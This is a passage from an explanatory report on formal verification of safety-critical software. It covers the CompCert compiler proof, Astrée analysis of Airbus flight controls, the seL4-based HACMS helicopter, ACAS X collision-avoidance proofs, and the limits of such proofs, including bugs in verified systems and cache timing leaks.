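Requiring the source program S and the compiled program C to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict for the C language. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. The C standard lets the compiler call them in either order, so the source program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program can only print "gf".

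The standard also leaves some actions *undefined*, so a compiler may do anything with a program that performs them. One example is writing to the third element of a two-element array. If nothing reads that element, CompCert may remove the write, and the compiled program then finishes normally even though the source program contains an error.

The theorem therefore allows the compiled program to have fewer behaviours than the source, but no new ones:

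if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C without reporting an error. S is *safe* if none of its possible runs does anything undefined. The theorem is again a statement of refinement, with the C source program S as the abstract description and the machine-level program C as the detailed one. The current version is slightly stronger and also covers unsafe programs, for which the compiled code may replace undefined behaviour with something better defined.

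If every behaviour of S meets a requirement, such as "never sends a command outside the permitted range", then so does every behaviour of C, because every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S. A programmer can therefore prove that the source program meets a requirement and rely on the compiled code to meet it too. The theorem covers all such requirements, so Leroy needed to prove it only once.

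A compiler that rejects every program would also satisfy the theorem. Leroy treated this as a question of quality that testing should settle. The theorem gives little protection to a program that divides by zero or reads outside an array, so someone has to show separately that the source code has no such errors. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, offers a tool for this called Astrée, which reports every possible run-time error along with some false alarms.

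### A chain of fifteen translations

The proof covers the compiler's translation of a C program, represented as a tree, into a similar representation of assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. According to CompCert's manual, this translation takes 15 passes and uses eight intermediate languages. Early passes choose an order of evaluation and make C's implicit conversions between number types explicit. Later passes choose instructions, remove redundant calculations and decide where each value is stored.

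Each language in the chain needs its own mathematical definition. In 2009, these definitions took 300 to 600 lines of Rocq for each intermediate language and 1,100 for the C subset at the start of the chain. Leroy used more languages than usual for a compiler because he found it easier to prove the correctness of a small step between two nearly identical languages than of a large step within a single language. He described the compiler as unremarkable, built from textbook methods of the early 1990s.

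The proofs for the separate passes combine easily. If the second program allows every behaviour of the third, and the first allows every behaviour of the second, then the first allows every behaviour of the third. Russell and colleagues hoped in 2015 to verify AI designs from their components in this way. It works in CompCert because every pass has the same type of guarantee, and the definition of each intermediate language specifies exactly what one pass gives the next.

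### One pass on a small program

Leroy explained the *register allocation* pass in the most detail. Before this pass, the program keeps its values in *temporaries* and can use any number of them. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage cells inside it. The pass assigns each temporary to a register or, if none is free, to a slot in the much slower main memory. Two temporaries can share a register if the program never needs both values at once.

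Here is a small program that computes (a + b) × (a − b), before and after the pass. The assignment φ puts a, t2 and t3 in register R1, b in R2, and t1 in R3.

| Step | With temporaries | With registers | Registers after the step, for a = 5 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1 = a + b | R3 = R1 + R2 | R1 = 5, R2 = 3, R3 = 8 |
| 2 | t2 = a − b | R1 = R1 − R2 | R1 = 2, R2 = 3, R3 = 8 |
| 3 | t3 = t1 × t2 | R1 = R3 × R1 | R1 = 16, R2 = 3, R3 = 8 |
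| 4 | return t3 | return R1 | returns 16 |

As with seL4, the proof needs a relation between the states of the two programs. A natural first attempt is that every temporary always equals the contents of its register. This fails after step 2, when a is still 5 in the original program but R1 holds 2. The failure is harmless, though, because nothing reads a after step 2. A temporary is *live* at some point in the program if a later step may still read its present value. The relation that works, written ∼, requires the two programs to be at the same point with the same memory contents, and

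R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every temporary r that is live at that point

where R gives the values of the temporaries and R′ the contents of the registers. The proof must then show that the relation survives every step:

if s ∼ s′ and s → s₂, then there is an s₂′ with s′ → s₂′ and s₂ ∼ s₂′

Before step 2, a, b and t1 are live, so the relation guarantees that R1 holds a, R2 holds b and R3 holds t1. The original program sets t2 to a − b. The new one puts R1 − R2, which is also a − b, into R1, the register assigned to t2. Only t1 and t2 are live afterwards, and R3 still holds t1 because the step did not change it. The relation is therefore still true after the step, whatever numbers a and b are.

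This argument relies on t1 and t2 being in different registers. If the allocator had put t2 in R3 as well, step 2 would have overwritten t1, and the program would have returned 2 × 2 = 4.

CompCert's proof repeats the same reasoning for each kind of instruction, including memory access, branches and function calls, so it covers every program. Each step must also perform the same inputs and outputs in the original and compiled programs. Leroy said the case-by-case work was routine once he had found the right relation between the two programs' states.

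Unlike the seL4 proof, the CompCert proof starts from the original, more abstract program and finds a matching step in the translated one. This direction is easier because the proof can follow the source program's run from beginning to end. It is enough because the languages lower in the chain are deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same run. If the translated program can behave as the original does, it therefore cannot behave in any other way.

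### An unproved algorithm and a proved checker

Finding a good assignment φ is hard. Two temporaries *interfere* if they are live at the same time, and the allocator must give them different places. The task is like colouring a map with few colours, with interfering temporaries as neighbouring countries and registers as colours. No known method always finds the best colouring quickly, so compilers use rules of thumb that usually do well. Leroy chose a well-known one by Lal George and Andrew Appel, judged it difficult to prove correct, and didn't try. He wrote it in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and had a small checker examine each assignment it produced. Leroy wrote the checker in Rocq and proved that it accepts an assignment only if three conditions hold:

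- Temporaries that interfere have different places.
- No temporary sits in a hardware register that it interferes with, such as one that a function call will overwrite.
- Whole numbers are in places meant for whole numbers, and fractional ones in places meant for fractional ones.

If the checker finds a violation, the compiler stops with an error. The proof of the pass uses only these conditions, just as the argument about step 2 used only the fact that t1 and t2 had different registers.

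If a verified checker accepts compiled code only when the code preserves the behaviour of the source program, an engineer can use the checker on the output of any compiler, even a buggy one, and the two together satisfy CompCert's theorem.

The checker is easier to prove correct than the allocator because it doesn't decide where to put temporaries. To prove the allocator itself correct, Leroy would have had to show that no sequence of its decisions, such as which temporary to place next or when to use memory instead of a register, could break a condition. With 100 temporaries and 30 registers, there are about 10^148 possible assignments, but the checker has to compare at most 4,950 pairs of temporaries. The checker's proof also doesn't depend on how the allocator works, so programmers can improve the allocator without redoing the proof. Leroy's group used the same approach for other optimisations,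 including one that reorders instructions, and version 2.0 of CompCert (2013) introduced a new allocator whose output is also checked afterwards.

A checker guarantees that no wrong result is accepted, but it does not guarantee that the compiler will produce a result. A bug in the allocator can therefore leave the user with an error message and no program. For colouring, a few comparisons are enough to check whether an assignment is valid. But no checker can decide in every case whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so a general checker must sometimes reject correct translations.

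The checker also needs a complete list of interferences, which verified code supplies. That code can safely list too many. If it counts a temporary as live when nothing will read it, the compiled program may waste a register but still gives the right answer. Leroy therefore proved that the list leaves nothing out, but not that it is as short as possible.

### Six years of computer time

Between 2008 and 2011, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on a large scale using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, they suspected a bug in that compiler. This works only if every program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid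 the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard. Majority voting would miss an error that most compilers shared, but the testers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong number.

Researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading open-source compiler. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

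Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, the unproved code that reads the C text and prepares it for the proved passes. One came from a function that checks whether −1 is at most 1 or 0, depending on an input. This is always true, but the code CompCert 1.6 produced returned false because it compared the values as numbers that cannot be negative. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proved part to cover such conversions between number types.

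Two other bugs involved the proof's assumptions. CompCert produced PowerPC instructions that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory at once, although the instruction's 16-bit field for the amount is too small to hold that number. CompCert's mathematical model of the processor did not include this limit, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, rejected the instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

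After the front-end fixes, the Csmith team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. In early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. They had found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, where the optimisations are, but found none there in CompCert.

Csmith did not generate programs with fractional numbers, text strings or recursion, among other features, so it could have missed bugs there. CompCert also optimises less than GCC and LLVM, which gives it fewer chances to introduce bugs. This can't be the whole explanation, because with optimisation switched off Csmith still found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM. The experiment is good evidence for the value of the proof because the testers were outsiders with a strong incentive to find bugs in CompCert, and the bugs they found were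 all in places that the proof did not cover.

### What users still have to trust

CompCert's manual puts the proved share of the compiler's algorithms at about 90 percent. The C preprocessor is not in it, partly because nobody has a mathematical specification for it to meet. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything else that could make the compiled code wrong, using CompCert's official releases and two variants. The main items are:

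- the mathematical definitions of C and of each processor's instructions
- the unproved front-end code, which is smaller than it was in 2011
- the code that expands the final instructions and prints them as text, and then the assembler and the linker, which joins the pieces into one executable file
- conventions for exchanging values with code from other compilers
- Rocq's checking program, the tool that converts the compiler from Rocq into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler

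Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no bug in the proved parts of CompCert. Of the bugs they described, two were in the front end, and most were in the code that expands and prints instructions at the end of compilation. For example, CompCert sometimes printed the inputs of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. On four kinds of processor, it could also produce wrong code for copying a block of memory, because of a faulty test for whether two registers were the same. The compiler, assembler and linker reported no errors. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé thought systematic testing would catch them.

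They also found mistakes that had not yet done any harm. Some of CompCert's final instructions stand for several real ones, which overwrite a spare register. The developers have to state in Rocq which registers each instruction overwrites, and for several processors they had left some out. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But if someone had added a common optimisation, which skips saving a function's return address when the function calls no others, CompCert could have generated wrong code on some processors even though all its proofs still passed.

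Researchers have worked hard to remove Rocq's conversion tool from the trusted base, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug that came from it. They would rather see CompCert's model of each processor tested against the real processor. The seL4 team does not use CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser's explanation that the two proofs use different logics and that his team cannot be certain they assume the same meaning for C.

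### Size, speed and use

In 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14 percent of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10 percent and the proof 76 percent, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2016 CompCert had grown to 100,000 lines, about half the length of seL4's original proof, and had taken six person-years.

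The proof took modest effort partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq itself. He could therefore prove things about the program directly, without a second large proof like the one that connected seL4's model to its C code. Programs written in such a language pause occasionally, which is acceptable in a compiler but not in a kernel.

Automatic tools may reduce the work further. In *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (2026), Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, described a tool that can prove a compiler correct without human hints, even for a language new to the tool. He believes it is the first general tool to do so.

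Code compiled with CompCert runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, which is often the relevant comparison for safety-critical software. On 64-bit Arm processors, it reaches about 90 percent of the speed of code from GCC's first optimisation level. CompCert does worse on heavy matrix arithmetic because it does not optimise loops. When Airbus compiled a complete flight-control program (about 4 megabytes of assembly code) with CompCert, the program became smaller and engineers could guarantee a shorter worst-case running time.

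AbsInt has sold the compiler since 2015. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* lists a nuclear energy certification project, for which the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the compiler in 2017, and undisclosed projects at Airbus in Toulouse. The most significant approval came in early 2026, for a computer on board the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time that makers of critical aircraft software could claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler. This means proofs about the source code can replace some tests of the compiled program.

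The latest release on CompCert's website is version 3.17, from February 2026. Its release notes list a few bug fixes, including corrections to minor arithmetic errors in the unproved front end.

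## What has been proved about aircraft software?

CompCert's approval for the ATR airliners depends on a proof about a compiler. Other proofs cover the programs that fly aircraft. These are all called "verified", but what has been proved differs greatly from one program to another. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, thought that this loose use of the word had undermined confidence in formal methods. They recommended that anyone who calls a system verified specify exactly what the proof covers and what it assumes.

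Airbus proved that flight-control code never performs an illegal operation such as dividing by zero. DARPA's HACMS programme rebuilt a helicopter's computer so that an attacker inside one part could not reach the others. A team working with the developers of a collision-avoidance system proved under what conditions its advice keeps aircraft apart, a property much closer to what passengers care about. Among these proofs, those that establish stronger properties cover less of the running software.

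### Run-time errors in Airbus flight controls

A *run-time error* is an illegal operation such as dividing by zero, writing outside an array or computing a number too large for its type. CompCert's theorem gives little protection against many of these errors, because they are undefined actions. The requirement to avoid them is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one.

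The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing an analyser called Astrée in 2001 to prove automatically that C programs have no run-time errors. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* explains that no tool can decide in every case whether a program will go wrong. The designers therefore let Astrée sometimes warn of an error that cannot happen (a *false alarm*), but never miss one that can. If it raises no alarms, it has proved that the program has no run-time errors.

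Astrée uses *abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyser works through the program with descriptions that each cover many values at once. The simplest description is a range. Suppose a sensor delivers a whole number x between 0 and 10:

| Step | Range the analyser computes | Values in real runs |
|---|---|---|
| y = x + 5 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
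| p = 100 / y | 6 to 20, no alarm | 6 to 20 |
| d = y − x | −5 to 15 | always 5 |
| q = 100 / d | alarm: d might be 0 | always 20 |

Both divisions are safe, but the analyser can prove this only for the first. To find the range of d, it subtracts one range from the other, and the lowest possible result is 5 − 10 = −5. The ranges do not record that y came from x. A richer type of description, called an *octagon*, records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. It would record that y − x = 5, and the alarm would disappear. Octagons take more computing time, so engineers can tell Astrée to use them only in the parts that need them.

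A flight-control program is essentially one long loop that reads the sensors, calculates and sends out commands at every tick of a clock. For one program, Airbus set the limit at 3.6 million ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts ten milliseconds. Astrée looks for ranges of values that another pass through the loop cannot enlarge, so it doesn't have to follow every tick. These ranges are invariants, like those in the seL4 proof, except that Astrée finds them itself. If a range keeps growing, Astrée *widens* it: it tries a much larger range and checks whether that one is stable. Widening a range too far causes false alarms.

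In November 2003, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC, with no false alarms. Proving the 8,700 lines of seL4 took eleven person-years. The difference is mostly because Astrée proved a weaker property, that the program had no run-time errors, which could also be true of a program that moved the rudder the wrong way. Souyris and Delmas, who both worked at Airbus, wrote in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that such a proof is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

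### From 467 alarms to none

Removing the alarms usually takes work. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris described analysing a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of these alarms came from one small routine. Astrée widened its ranges too often when analysing it, so an input between about −5,000 and 6,700 seemed to give an output between −1 million and 1.4 million. When the program used the routine again on values derived from that output, the result seemed to overflow. Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained. Most of those depended on a routine that looks up values in a table and divides by the gap between neighbouring entries. In the example the engineers examined, the gap was always greater than 1, but Astrée had combined all the rows, so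 its ranges allowed a gap of zero. The engineers told it to analyse each row separately, which left 11 alarms.

At least one of those alarms was real. The program checked that two inputs were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum. The inputs could change between the check and the second read, so the sum could be zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

They had to resolve every alarm because Astrée assumes that the program stops when an error occurs. Suppose i can be anything from 0 to 10, and the program writes to element i of a four-element array. Astrée reports that line and from then on assumes that i is at most 3. In a real run, the bad write might set another variable to zero and cause a division by zero on the next line, which Astrée would not report.

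The proof also assumes that every input stays within a set range, which engineers must give to Astrée. If a sensor delivers a value outside its range, the proof no longer applies.

Astrée is so precise partly because its developers tailored it to one family of programs. Airbus generates these control programs automatically from diagrams, and their tasks run in a fixed order. By 2009, Astrée could handle 500,000 lines of such code (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*). Programs whose tasks can interrupt one another are harder to analyse. The French research agency ANR funded an extension for these, called AstréeA, and Airbus supplied a 1.6-million-line program as a test case. After four years, AstréeA could analyse the whole program, though it still raised many alarms.

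### When a proof can replace a test

Regulators assess airliner software under the DO-178C standard, which sorts programs into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. According to the seL4 project's guide to certification, level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and level E has none. Meeting the objectives has traditionally required a lot of testing. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. DO-178C appeared in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets proofs replace some of the tests.

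Airbus had already started doing this by agreement with the authorities. In 2002 it began to replace some tests of individual functions in the A380's software with *unit proof*, and it later did the same for the A350 and the A400M military transport. For each C function, an engineer writes a contract, which specifies what must be true when the function starts and when it finishes. A tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. A successful proof establishes functional correctness, but only for that function. Moy and Ledinot reported that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier.

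When engineers use tests, DO-178C requires them to measure how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test or requirement, or to code that nobody asked for. A proof does not run any code, so DO-333 asks for other evidence:

- Engineers must prove each requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof.
- The requirements must specify the output for every input condition.
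- No output may depend on an input unless the design says so.
- People must review the code for parts that do not correspond to any requirement.

The second rule would catch the two-clause specification of the program that returns the larger of two numbers, because that specification allowed many different answers. None of the rules is guaranteed to catch a requirement that nobody thought of. Moy and Ledinot wrote that the errors found in systems in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

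In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a complete avionics program meets its requirements. They also expected testing on real hardware to remain compulsory. Aircraft makers often develop flight computers and their software together, and the tests find faults in both. Airbus engineers also analyse the compiled code, because unit proofs cover only the C source code.

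### A helicopter under attack

HACMS aimed to keep vehicles safe even while their computers were under attack. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that had been flying autonomously for years. In 2013, a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how the project then rebuilt the software around seL4. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, did most of the rebuilding.

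The helicopter has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and controls the motors, and a mission computer, which handles the camera and the radio link to the ground. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. The engineers changed it in steps:

1. They put the whole program, including Linux, in a *virtual machine* (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This alone did not make it any safer.
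2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for the ground link and one for the camera, and moved access to the network into a separate component. Channels between these parts carried only the messages they needed.
3. They rewrote the ground link, the encryption and the mission manager as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
4. They assessed the security of the whole design from its structure and from what they knew about each part.

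The camera software stayed on Linux because rewriting it would have taken too much work for the benefit. The design treats this software as potentially hostile. It has no access to the encryption keys and cannot send commands to the flight computer directly. The project verified the parts of the mission computer to very different degrees:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | proof of functional correctness and isolation |
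| initial capabilities of each part | automatic proof that they match the engineers' diagram |
| start-up program | proof about a detailed model of it, but not its code |
| mission manager, encryption, ground link | written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors; no proof of functional correctness |
| network component | ordinary C, with no proof; an intruder could alter only encrypted messages |
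| camera and Wi-Fi software, with Linux | isolation only |

A tool also generated proofs for one type of channel between parts. The final step, from these theorems to the security of the whole helicopter, was still an informal argument. It assumed that nobody could break the encryption and did not cover radio jamming. None of the theorems concerns how well the flight computer flies the helicopter.

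In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, and flew a routine mission around nearby hills. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The red team had all the source code and documentation and could see all communication with the ground. The project had also given them full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

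The flight was a single test, and the kernel's developers wrote this account of it. It is still useful evidence, because the attackers were outsiders with more access than a real intruder would normally have. The theorem already covered anything the camera software might do, so the flight mainly tested the theorem's assumptions and the unproved parts of the system.

The method works for requirements that can be enforced by dividing the system into parts, such as "only authorised commands reach the flight computer". Klein and colleagues expected diminishing returns when a requirement depends on many large trusted parts or when the system's structure changes while it runs.

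In 2014, Potts and colleagues reported that the seL4 proofs had cost $362 per line of code for functional correctness and $78 for security. They thought the work could be repeated for about $200 a line. They worked for the kernel's own research group and for General Dynamics, which planned to bring seL4 to market, so they had reasons to favour a low estimate. Klein and colleagues compared seL4 with an unverified kernel of similar size, which took six person-years to develop. By their count, seL4 and its proofs took 3.3 times as much work. These figures are for the kernel alone. Other systems can reuse its proofs, and they estimated that each suitable system would need person-weeks of extra proof work.

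### Advice that prevents collisions

Large passenger aircraft must carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designed a successor called ACAS X, which can give 16 different instructions, or *advisories*, all about vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

The designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for collisions and a small one for each advisory. From this model, rather than from hand-written rules, a computer calculated a score for every advisory in each of a huge number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system estimates the scores for the present situation from the nearest entries. In one version, the table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions.

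No one can prove that ACAS X prevents every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. The table was also too big for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead asked when following a given advisory is certain to prevent a collision. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which gives each aircraft a surrounding zone shaped like a hockey puck.

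They modelled an encounter as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with separate decisions, such as a new advisory. The model assumes that:

- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the other aircraft, the *intruder*, also keeps its vertical speed.
- The pilot starts to follow an advisory within five seconds, accelerating vertically at a quarter of gravity or more. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, the pilot reacts within three seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity or more.
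- Before the pilot reacts, the aircraft may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity.

In the simplest case, the pilot reacts immediately and the planes fly straight towards each other. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at speed v, the advisory demands at least u, and the pilot accelerates at a. If the intruder is flying level, the lowest path that follows the advisory has this height after t seconds:

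vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

For example, a plane in level flight (v = 0) gets the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so the plane reaches that speed in about three seconds. From then on, it is at least 25t − 39 feet above its starting height, where t is the number of seconds since the advisory. An intruder at the same altitude is approaching at 800 feet per second. If it starts 8,500 feet away, it comes within 500 feet horizontally after ten seconds. By then the plane has climbed at least 211 feet and is still climbing, so the advisory is safe. If the intruder starts only 4,500 feet away, it comes that close after five seconds, when the plane may have climbed only 86 feet, less than the 100 it needs. The advisory is safe if the intruder starts more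 than about 4,940 feet away.

The *safe region* of an advisory is the set of all situations in which following it is sure to prevent a collision. Jeannin and colleagues found formulas for the boundaries of these regions and extended them to pilots who react late and to encounters that are not head-on. They then used KeYmaera, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, to prove that the aircraft never collide if the encounter starts in the safe region of the first advisory and the system issues a new advisory only when the situation is in that advisory's safe region. This holds however often the advice changes.

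The theorem is about the motion of aircraft, so it is equally true of ACAS X and of any other system that gives this type of advice. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the same team checked ACAS X itself by comparing its table with the formulas at the table's grid points. In parts of the table, the recommended advisory was one the formulas proved safe. Elsewhere the team found counterexamples, situations in which following the table's advice could lead to a collision, and reported them to the ACAS X developers.

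Real aircraft might still avoid a collision in a counterexample. The formulas reject any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and may strengthen or reverse its advice in time. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance when the ground is close.

Agreement with the formulas also doesn't guarantee safety in the air, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the advisory and that the intruder doesn't turn. A pilot may instead obey an air traffic controller. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older system and a controller had given conflicting instructions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021) relaxed the restrictions on the intruder by treating the two aircraft as players in a game who make independent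 decisions.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested that others could apply their method to systems designed by machine learning, because the formulas do not depend on how a system chooses its advice. Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace a table of this kind. But checking a network is much harder than checking every entry of a table, because a network can receive any combination of inputs within its range.

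## What made these proofs possible, and where do they stop?

seL4, CompCert and the verified aircraft programs do very different jobs, but their proofs depended on much the same conditions. Each proof had a precise specification, far simpler than the code. The code stayed fixed, or changed slowly together with its proof, and its authors had usually designed it to be easy to verify. The program was small, it ran in surroundings that people could model, and enough users shared the result to repay the cost. Every one of these conditions has failed somewhere, sometimes in verified software itself.

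### A specification simpler than the code

CompCert has the easiest specification. One sentence, that the compiled program adds no behaviour to the source program, covers the whole compiler. Airbus's proofs about run-time errors are also easy to specify, because the requirement is the same for every program. A kernel is harder because its specification must describe what each call does. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) compared the specification with the C code for each seL4 call and found that their lengths grow in proportion. A large program will therefore have a large specification of its behaviour, which people can also get wrong. The paper's remedy is to prove short, general properties about the long specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality.

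A specification can also be too weak, like the two-clause one for the larger of two numbers. In his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Gernot Heiser gave the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the result is in increasing order, is as long as the original list and contains no new numbers. Given 1, 0, 1, a faulty program could return 0, 0, 1 and still meet that specification. Adding the missing requirement, that each number occurs equally often in both lists, makes the proof longer but leaves the code unchanged.

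Researchers have found the same kind of gap in real verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and checked whether bugs known from unverified systems also occurred in the verified ones. They also built a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages, cuts disk writes short and makes calls to the operating system fail.

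After more than eight months, 16 bugs had been found in the verified systems. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None was in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the computers agree, which were the main subject of the proofs. Four unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs between them in a single year, with at least one in each.

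One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A network can deliver the same message twice, so a server that doesn't recognise repeats may add 2 to a counter when asked to add 1. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the check off, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the application running on the server could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

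seL4 has a gap of its own here. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, pointed out that a developer who reads the kernel's reference manual will expect somewhat more than the team has proved.

### Surroundings that people can model

A compiler's environment is easy to describe, because it reads one file and writes another, and mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions cover nearly everything that matters. Networks and disks are less predictable, and most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about them. For example, Verdi's server could only handle client requests that arrived in one piece, and it crashed when it received half of one. It also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar sent updates in a way that allows the network to duplicate them,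 and it applied an old duplicate on top of newer data.

Another Verdi bug was in code generated from the proved part. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function met its specification, but the proof did not cover memory use. IronFleet, which left the least code unproved, had no bugs in its connecting code.

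A proof also depends on the verification tools working correctly. IronFleet's build program read the proof checker's output only as far as the first message, which reported no errors. If the underlying solver crashed, the crash was reported in a later message that the build program never read, so the build program would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The solver did crash, because the package included libraries for the wrong type of processor.

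Proofs also aren't worthwhile in environments that nobody can model well enough. Klein told MIRI that it may make little sense to verify a system if the world behaves so randomly that even the best possible system would be right only half the time. He expected verification to be most useful where people can describe both the requirements and the system precisely.

### Leaks through timing

Even a processor is harder to model than it seems. seL4's hardware model leaves out time, and an attacker can use time to get round the kernel's isolation. The usual route is through a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose two programs, S and T, take turns on one processor, and the kernel lets no data pass between them:

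1. S reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. T runs. It reads one part of its memory if a secret bit is 0 and another part if the bit is 1, and its data push some of S's data out of the cache.
3. S reads its own memory again and times each read. The slow reads reveal which part of the cache T used, and so the secret bit.

S never accesses T's memory, so this leak is consistent with everything the seL4 team has proved. Spectre, a type of processor attack made public in January 2018, uses the same method to get stolen data out.

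Heiser's group calls its remedy *time protection*. The kernel gives S and T separate parts of the large caches outside the processor core. Whenever it switches between S and T, it clears the caches and other hidden state inside the core. Clearing can take longer when there is more to clear, and that difference would itself be a signal, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed.

The group tested this on Arm and x86 processors in 2019. In *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (2020), Heiser, Murray and Klein reported that it could be effective with little overhead, but that existing hardware did not fully support it. An instruction set, the official description of what a processor's instructions do, deliberately omits timing, so programmers have no dependable way to clear all the hidden state. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*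 (2022) proposes an addition to RISC-V, an open instruction set, that would provide one.

The attempt to prove that time protection works relies entirely on a new contract of this kind between hardware and software, so it assumes that chip makers will keep to the contract. Lau's (2026) MIT doctoral thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, addresses the chip makers' side with methods for proving that a processor design leaks nothing beyond what such a contract permits.

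Communication between programs makes the problem harder. Suppose program S may send data to program T through a shared page of memory, but no information may flow back. When T reads the page, it changes what is in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own reads. The kernel therefore has to clear selected parts of the large caches as well. In September 2026 Sison presented designs for this that his team had not yet verified. Adding time protection had also broken many of seL4's existing correctness proofs, though the team had by then dealt with the main cause.

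### The price of size

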